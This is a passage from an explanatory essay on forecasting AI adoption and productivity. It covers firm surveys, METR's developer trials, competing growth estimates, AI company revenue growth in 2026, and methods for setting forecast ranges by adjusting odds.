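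The J-curve is hard to use as a forecast because productivity would be weak early on both for a technology that will eventually raise it and for one that never will. Telling them apart requires evidence that firms are reorganising. For AI, the best evidence comes from extra questions the Census Bureau asked in the winter of 2025–26. Tabarrok reports that 64% of firms using AI had changed nothing about their business to use it, while 15% had trained existing staff, 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills. Since fewer than a fifth of firms used AI at the time, at most about 7% of all firms had reorganised anything. Most firms therefore have little hidden investment that could raise their productivity later. They may still reorganise, but then most of the dip in productivity is yet to come.

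Some costs have already appeared. The New York Fed (2026) notes that demand from AI companies has been raising prices for two years, and that buyers of consumer electronics are now paying more because parts such as memory chips cost more.

### What executives expected

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. Nine in ten had seen no effect from AI on employment or on productivity, measured as sales per employee. But over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%, or about 0.75% a year. The survey also covered employees in the United States, who expected AI to add jobs at their firms.

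The executives expected the share of firms using AI to rise only from 69% to 75%, so nearly all of the gain would have to come from firms that already use AI and mostly see no effect from it. This is possible because the tools are improving and many firms have barely started using them. But these gains are much harder for firms to forecast than their own AI use, which they have forecast fairly accurately since 2023. A manager can see whether staff use a chatbot, but has to guess what sales per employee would have been without it.

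Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American finance chiefs at about the same time and got much higher answers. On average, the finance chiefs said AI had raised labour productivity at their firms by 1.8% in 2025, and they expected 3.0% in 2026. The researchers also calculated productivity from the finance chiefs' answers about how much AI had changed revenue and the number of employees. By that measure, the gain for 2025 was only about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services, and about 0.4% in other sectors.

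Baslandze and colleagues think the likely reason is that better work takes time to turn into revenue. They note that the same panel's forecasts of sales, prices and wages a year ahead have been close to what happened. But firms' accounts record sales, prices and wages and not the effect of AI, so the finance chiefs may simply be overestimating it. American labour productivity has grown about 2.4% a year since 2022, so if 1.8% were typical of the whole economy, AI would account for most of the growth in 2025, which few economists believe.

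### Programmers who expected to be faster

One experiment shows how large this kind of overestimate can be. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid 16 experienced programmers to work on large software projects they already knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether AI was allowed for each task, and compared the times.

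| Who forecast | Expected change in time with AI | Actual change | Actual time with AI divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmers, before starting | 24% less | 19% more | 1.6 |
| Machine learning experts | 38% less | 19% more | 1.9 |
| Economists | 39% less | 19% more | 2.0 |

Afterwards the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. A survey then would have recorded a large gain, although the measured times showed a loss. The loss might not occur elsewhere. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards, the programmers had worked on them for five years on average, and fewer than half had used the main AI coding tool before. Becker and colleagues warn that the result does not mean AI is useless in other settings or that later models won't help in this one.

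Later models probably did help. In a second trial that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten programmers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR considers them too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. If 18% is about right, the programmers' original forecast of 24% was badly wrong in early 2025 but fairly close less than a year later, so their mistake was partly about timing.

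In another survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question, and the median claimed speed-up was 3 times. Respondents put the gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, around the time the first trial measured a slowdown, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. Repeating the survey in 2027 would show whether people's beliefs matched their earlier forecast, but it wouldn't measure the actual gain.

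METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave everyone AI, which avoids the problem of programmers refusing to work without it. Some got a newer model, Fable 5, and others an older one, Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. The group with the newer model got as far in about 4.4 hours as the other group did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compared two models, it doesn't show how much faster people are with AI than without it.

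### Motives and outcomes

In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, which compared firms' expected and actual AI use, Highfill and Samuels also examined whether early adopters got what they wanted. In a 2019 government survey, firms using AI gave reasons for using it, such as automating work or offering a wider range of products. Highfill and Samuels compared these reasons with later data on output, inputs and productivity in each industry.

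According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, firms sometimes got the result they wanted from AI, but often their motive for adopting it had no clear link to what followed. The clearest link was with research and development, which became a larger part of production. Highfill and Samuels suggest that firms may be planning changes that don't yet show in the data. The industry figures are also too coarse to isolate the effect on adopters, because only about 3.4% of firms were using AI in 2018 and even large gains at those firms would hardly move an industry's average.

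Other industry comparisons have the same weakness. Highfill and Samuels's *Early Estimates* found that labour productivity and TFP grew much faster after 2021 in the industries that used AI most. But an industry could be in that group with only about 7% of its firms using AI, and the result weakened when they assumed a different date for AI becoming widespread. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, by Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, found stronger output growth since 2020 where more workers said they used AI often, but not where more firms told the Census Bureau they used it. The paper compared AI use in 2025 and 2026 with growth up to 2024, so fast-growing industries may simply have been quicker to adopt AI.

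### Building data centres is not a productivity gain

AI can raise economic output before it makes anyone more productive, because building data centres is itself economic activity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who was President Obama's chief economic adviser, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate the size of this effect. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but this raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Most of the equipment was imported, and imports don't add to American GDP. The estimate rises to about 0.6% when it includes the stock market boom, which made people richer and more willing to spend.

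These are simulations from one model, as Furman stresses, and they leave out any effect of AI on productivity. He thinks a small effect has begun, but calls the signs of it "debatable and not large". If the building boom ended and share prices lost their AI gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year. A forecaster who had treated the boom as proof that AI was producing economic gains would then probably mistake the slowdown for proof that it wasn't.

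Productivity growth has risen, and economists disagree about why. Output per hour grew 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown 2.4% a year since 2022, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued that the economy was entering the J-curve's "harvest phase" (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), who are Federal Reserve staff, concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most of the improvement began before generative AI spread and that AI's own effect was still small, though they expect it to become large.

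By July the figures looked less favourable to Brynjolfsson. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, said that productivity growth had slowed in 2026 and that by his calculation TFP was falling, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026), a Chinese business news report. Productivity statistics are noisy, so a few quarters can't settle the question.

### Forecasts of AI's effect on growth

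Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of more than 20. One of the lowest is by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who predicted that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He got this figure by multiplying the share of the economy's work that AI would take over or assist, about 4.6%, by the average cost saving on that work, about 14.4%.

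The answer depends almost entirely on those two numbers. With a share of 20% and a saving of 40%, the same formula gives 8% over ten years, twelve times as much. Acemoglu took his saving from early chatbot experiments, run before companies sold agents that could finish long programming tasks. Based on a study of computer vision, he also assumed that only about a quarter of the tasks AI could help with would be worth automating within ten years. According to Baslandze and colleagues, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used a similar method with a range of assumptions and got between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. The low end is about the same as Acemoglu's figure.

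Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with electricity and computers, and estimated that it would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Both of those technologies succeeded, so the comparison may overstate AI's gains. In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI would add just under 1.5 points a year for ten years once it was widely used.

In the interview with 冯, Furman expected labour productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, and rejected the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Output per hour doubles in 28 years at 2.5% growth and in a little over seven years at 10%.

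| Forecast | Extra productivity growth per year | Can anyone check it yet? |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | At most 0.07 points | Partly, and it looks too low |
| Executives in four countries, 2025–26 | About 0.5 points | At the end of 2028 |
| Aghion and Bunel, by tasks | 0.07 to 1.24 points | In the mid-2030s |
| Aghion and Bunel, by past technologies | 0.8 to 1.3 points | In the mid-2030s |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Just under 1.5 points | Ten years after wide adoption |
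| American finance chiefs, for 2026 | 3.0 points at their own firms | In early 2027, from their own later answers |

Acemoglu forecast a maximum gain over ten years, so evidence can refute the forecast early. Furman thinks AI may already have added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity since 2019. If he is right, AI has produced three quarters of Acemoglu's maximum in the first few years, while most firms still don't use it. The comparison is loose, because Furman's figure is a judgement and refers to output per hour, while Acemoglu's refers to TFP. Acemoglu's maximum is also only about 0.07 points a year. That is smaller than routine revisions to the productivity statistics, so no one could confirm an effect of that size from the national figures.

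Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon, an economist known for doubting that computers matched earlier inventions, chose something easier to measure. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) describes their $400 bet on productivity growth this decade, which Brynjolfsson wins if growth averages more than 1.8% a year through 2029. Furman calculates that it has averaged 2.1% since the end of 2019, so Gordon can win only if it averages less than about 1.2% a year for the rest of the decade, which would be slower than in the years before the pandemic.

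Brynjolfsson will probably collect the $400. But the bet covers productivity growth from any cause, so a win won't show that AI was responsible.

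## How should a forecast of AI uptake use this record?

The size of past errors is more useful for forecasting AI uptake than their direction. Forecasts made five years ahead were often wrong by a factor of two or more, sometimes too low and sometimes too high. This justifies giving wide ranges, but not raising every forecast. To use the record, a forecaster first has to decide how closely AI resembles the four earlier technologies, and experts disagree about that.

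### Which past cases resemble AI?

Electricity, computers, mobile phones and the internet all succeeded, so anyone who compares AI only with them is assuming that AI will succeed too. That assumption is now fairly safe for the number of users, since a quarter of American firms and more than half of adults under 65 already use AI. The four cases are also not independent, because the internet spread first to people who had computers and later to people who had mobile phones.

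The best comparison depends on what one is forecasting. The internet is a reasonable guide to the number of users, because chatbots reach people much as free websites did. Electric motors and computers are better guides to productivity, because firms had to redesign their work around them. For investment, a useful comparison is the companies that laid fibre, which spent heavily before customers arrived, as AI companies are doing now. For systems that must work without supervision, driverless cars are probably a better guide than any of the four technologies.

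### The case for the usual pace

*AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. It distinguishes between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and firms to use the products. It argues that each step has its own speed limits, so better models alone won't speed up adoption much. The paper calls this decades-long transformation the median outcome but attaches no probabilities to it, so the forecast is hard to score.

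Safety is one limit on how fast AI is adopted. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, needed only a few hours because it could play against itself as often as its developers liked. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but their mistakes can kill people, so developers have taken more than two decades over a similar process. Prospect, a British magazine, reports that Narayanan and Kapoor have also studied hospital systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis, and that these systems often failed in real use.

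Firms also have to reorganise. Much of a firm's knowledge is in its employees' heads, and many firms don't want to share sensitive records with an AI company. Each firm may therefore have to work out for itself how to use AI tools.

People also take time to learn. ChatGPT's "thinking" models work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Users no longer had to learn when to switch models, so this barrier was easier to overcome than it had seemed.

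In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, a talk published by the newsletter How to Think About Technology in November 2026, a scholar of technology called adoption of generative AI so far "totally normal". Most people wait until early adopters have shown them that a tool is useful. A technology that spreads this way could do so quickly or slowly.

### The case for a faster pace

AI could spread faster than the earlier technologies because most users need no new hardware and AI systems can help install themselves.

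Narayanan and Kapoor agree that instant access is new, but they think it has made diffusion only slightly faster. People don't necessarily use a tool once they have access to it, and in the 1990s many people learned to use the internet at work or at a friend's house while they waited for PCs to get cheaper. The more the waiting and the learning overlapped, the less time instant access saves. Suppose PCs took 10 years to become affordable and people needed 15 years to learn to work with them. If people started learning only once they could afford a PC, the whole process took 25 years, and instant access would save 10. If they started learning two years into the wait, the process took 17 years, and instant access would save only two.

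The pair also point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later, because the curious had already tried it. That slowdown was not a sign of saturation, since ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025.

A newer argument is that AI can help install itself. A coding agent can write the software that connects an AI model to a company's records, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, reply that writing code was never the slow part. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which coding agents increased the number of lines written eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30%. People still had to decide what to build, check it and take responsibility for it. A 30% rise is large compared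 with earlier productivity gains, but the study found no increase in how much people used the mobile apps it examined.

AI could also spread without old firms changing much. Offsetting Behaviour's blog post *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes a warning from the trading firm Citadel Securities that AI systems might improve themselves rapidly without firms deploying them any faster. But firms that adopt AI quickly could take customers from slower ones, as the post's title suggests. Electricity spread partly this way, through new factories. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger and more productive firms use AI more, so its use would rise if those firms grew at the expense of others. One forecaster in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* expects slow adoption to delay effects on jobs but thinks competition from heavy users could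 speed up the adjustment.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The small effects that researchers have measured so far fit both views. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis that AI is a normal technology may be wrong, that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself, and that they would then probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong. That is a reason to keep the two views separate in a forecast. If 40% of firms would use AI by some date at the usual pace and 80% at a much faster one, the average of 60% is an outcome that neither side expects.

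### What the revenue of 2026 shows

You and Bye calculate that the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 7.5-fold in 2026 up to August. They suggest that coding agents may have become good enough in late 2025 to cause a single jump in revenue, as ChatGPT did earlier. OpenAI's revenue rose from about $28 million in 2022 to a rate of $1 billion a year in 2023, then growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Their other explanation is that AI may be on its way to automating much of the economy, in which case growth may stay fast for years.

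Much of the forecast depends on whether growth comes from diffusion, as more customers find uses for existing models, or from progress, as better models do things that older ones could not. Growth from diffusion slows as the market fills up. You and Bye ask whether each new level of ability starts its own S-curve or whether the whole market will saturate.

One year of revenue may not be enough to tell whether better models are raising the amount AI can eventually earn. Suppose revenue is $100 billion a year, today's models have a ceiling of $300 billion a year, and r in the logistic formula is 1. Without better models, revenue reaches $173 billion after one year and $273 billion after three. If new models double the ceiling at the end of each year, revenue is also $173 billion after one year but reaches $589 billion after three.

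You and Bye noticed that growth might already be slowing within 2026, and later figures support this. Between August and November the two companies' combined run rate rose from about $105 billion to about $131 billion, a rate of about 2.4-fold a year. The pattern looks more like a single jump, though 2.4-fold is still very fast and another generation of agents could raise the rate again.

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay on coding agents in June 2026, in the middle of the boom, but they measured the agents' effect by software releases and jobs, not revenue. The revenue is consistent with their argument, since a firm can pay for a lot of code without releasing much more software. It is harder to reconcile with their earlier claim that people make little use of AI tools, because firms often pay for coding agents by use.

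Forecasts of AI's abilities matter more if growth comes from better models. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored such forecasts over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. If better models drive revenue, these results are a reason to raise a revenue forecast, but a much weaker one if the main limit is how quickly firms reorganise.

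### Adjusting a forecast

If a forecaster wants to raise an estimate of AI uptake because mobile phone forecasts were too low, adjusting the odds, meaning the number of users for each non-user, works better than multiplying the percentage. Suppose the estimate is that 40% of firms will use AI by a certain date. Doubling it gives 80%, and tripling it gives 120%, which is impossible. The odds at 40% are 40 to 60, or 0.67, and doubling them gives 1.33, which is a share of 57%.

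| Original forecast | Odds halved | Odds doubled | Odds tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 18% | 25% |
| 40% | 25% | 57% | 67% |
| 80% | 67% | 89% | 92% |

This method suits adoption because the odds grow by the same factor every year on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. Doubling the odds therefore moves the whole curve earlier, by about two years if early growth is 40% a year. If only 80% of firms will ever use AI, the forecaster should compare the share of firms that use it with the share that will adopt it later. When 40% of firms use AI, both shares are 40%, and doubling the odds gives a forecast of 53%.

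Revenue has no such limit, so one can multiply and divide the forecast by the error factor. If the forecast is $100 billion, an error of a factor of two in either direction gives a range of $50 billion to $200 billion.

These adjustments are best used to set a range around the forecast. Raising every forecast would have improved those for mobile phones and internet users but worsened those for online shopping, connected devices, electricity after 1970 and driverless cars. Many AI forecasters have also already raised their figures because they expect AI to transform the economy. It makes sense to move the central figure when there is a specific mistake to correct, such as using an old starting figure or ignoring a probable fall in price. In the AI Digest survey, for example, using the right starting figure would have removed about half of the revenue error.

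Forecast ranges should also be wider for years further ahead. Suppose the typical error in a revenue forecast is a factor of 1.5 one year ahead. If each year's error is independent, the typical error four years ahead is a factor of 2.25, so a forecast of $400 billion needs a range of about $180 billion to $900 billion. If the forecaster has the growth rate wrong in the same direction every year, the factor is about 5, and the range is $80 billion to $2 trillion. Errors in official forecasts of electricity sales were closer to this second pattern.

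A range this wide is still useful to someone deciding what to build. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, advise officials to prepare for several plausible outcomes instead of optimising for one estimate. A company could do the same by building a data centre in stages.

### Building a forecast that people can check

A forecast should state exactly what it counts. *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* (Malik, 2025) contrasts the Census Bureau's survey, in which about 7% of American firms used AI, with a worldwide McKinsey survey that leaned towards large companies and put the figure at 78%. Definitions also matter for long-range forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

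A forecast should also have a date. Epoch AI projected that Anthropic's revenue could overtake OpenAI's in mid-2026 if both kept growing at their recent rates, about tenfold a year for Anthropic and about 3.4-fold for OpenAI. By You and Bye's figures, the two were roughly level at the end of March and Anthropic was well ahead by the end of July. The projection was right to within a few months, although the companies count revenue differently.

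A forecast's starting figure has to be recent and measured in the same way as the outcome. Malik found that a straight line was a good fit for the Census figures up to April 2025. Extending that line to November gives about 8%, but the actual share was about 10%. The Bureau widened its question that month, and even 10% was far too low a starting figure for forecasting answers to the new question.

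A forecast that looks more than a year or two ahead should try several ceilings. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) describes a mathematical model in which the ceiling for one technology rises as related ones develop, so even a good estimate of today's ceiling may become too low. The Census Bureau's figure for the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 25% a year later. The table extends that share along logistic curves with three different ceilings.

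| Ceiling | November 2027 | November 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of firms | 33% | 46% |
| 80% of firms | 34% | 62% |
| 100% of firms | 35% | 68% |

The ceiling hardly affects the forecast for 2027 but changes the forecast for 2030 by 22 points. These curves use only two surveys, and the wording changed between them, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Forecasters should predict the number of AI users, how much they use it, and its economic effect separately. Past forecasts were often too low for the number of users and too high for how much they would spend or how soon they would change their habits. Suppose a forecaster expects 60% of workers to use AI for a tenth of their hours, and expects it to save a fifth of the time in those hours. AI would then save 1.2% of all working time. If 75% of workers actually use it for a twentieth of their hours, with the same saving per hour of use, it saves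 only 0.75%, even though more people use it than forecast.

### What experts forecast now

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, runs a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who answer questions about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's first results. The table also gives a later forecast from the panel and one from the forecasting site Metaculus.

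| Forecast | Date | Median | Main difficulty in scoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours that AI assists | 2027 | 8% | "Assisted" doesn't show how much AI helped |
| The same | 2030 | 18% | The same |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 2030 | 7% | Nobody meters AI separately |
| Share of adults using AI for daily companionship | 2030 | 15% | Depends on how a survey defines companionship |
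| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 50% chance by then | Measures ability, not uptake |
| Change in US employment (Metaculus) | 2035 | 4% fall | Many other things affect employment |

The work-hours question is the most useful for judging uptake because it combines the number of users with how much they use AI. It has a date and a fairly clear source, either a later edition of a St. Louis Fed survey or a similar study that the institute's experts choose. But its starting figure was too low. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a page on a play-money prediction market, gives the panel's median for 2025 as 4%, while Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey for the St. Louis Fed had already found 5.7% that August.

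The panel's forecast for 2030 implies that the odds will grow about 5.3-fold in five years. Applying the same growth in odds to 5.7% gives about 24%. In *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, the traders' median was also about 24%, and they gave a 20% chance that AI would assist more than half of all work hours. Only a handful of people had traded, so this is weak support. A median of 18% also doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. Halving and doubling the odds gives a range of 10% to 31%.

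The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% probability to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. It changed this wording after a reader pointed out, in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, that the question had not asked for a probability. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest description of the world in 2030.

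The panel's forecast of AI's abilities already looks too slow. In June 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that the median expert saw a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. In November METR reported that public models already succeeded half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The length at which they succeed 80% of the time is shorter, but at that pace it will probably pass eight hours years before 2030. That does not mean firms will adopt AI years earlier than the panel expects.

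Turning the work-hours forecast into an economic one also requires an estimate of the saving on that work, as in Acemoglu's calculation. If AI saves 15% of the hours it assists, a rise in AI-assisted work from 4% to 18% of all hours over five years would save about 2.1% of total working time, or roughly 0.4% a year.
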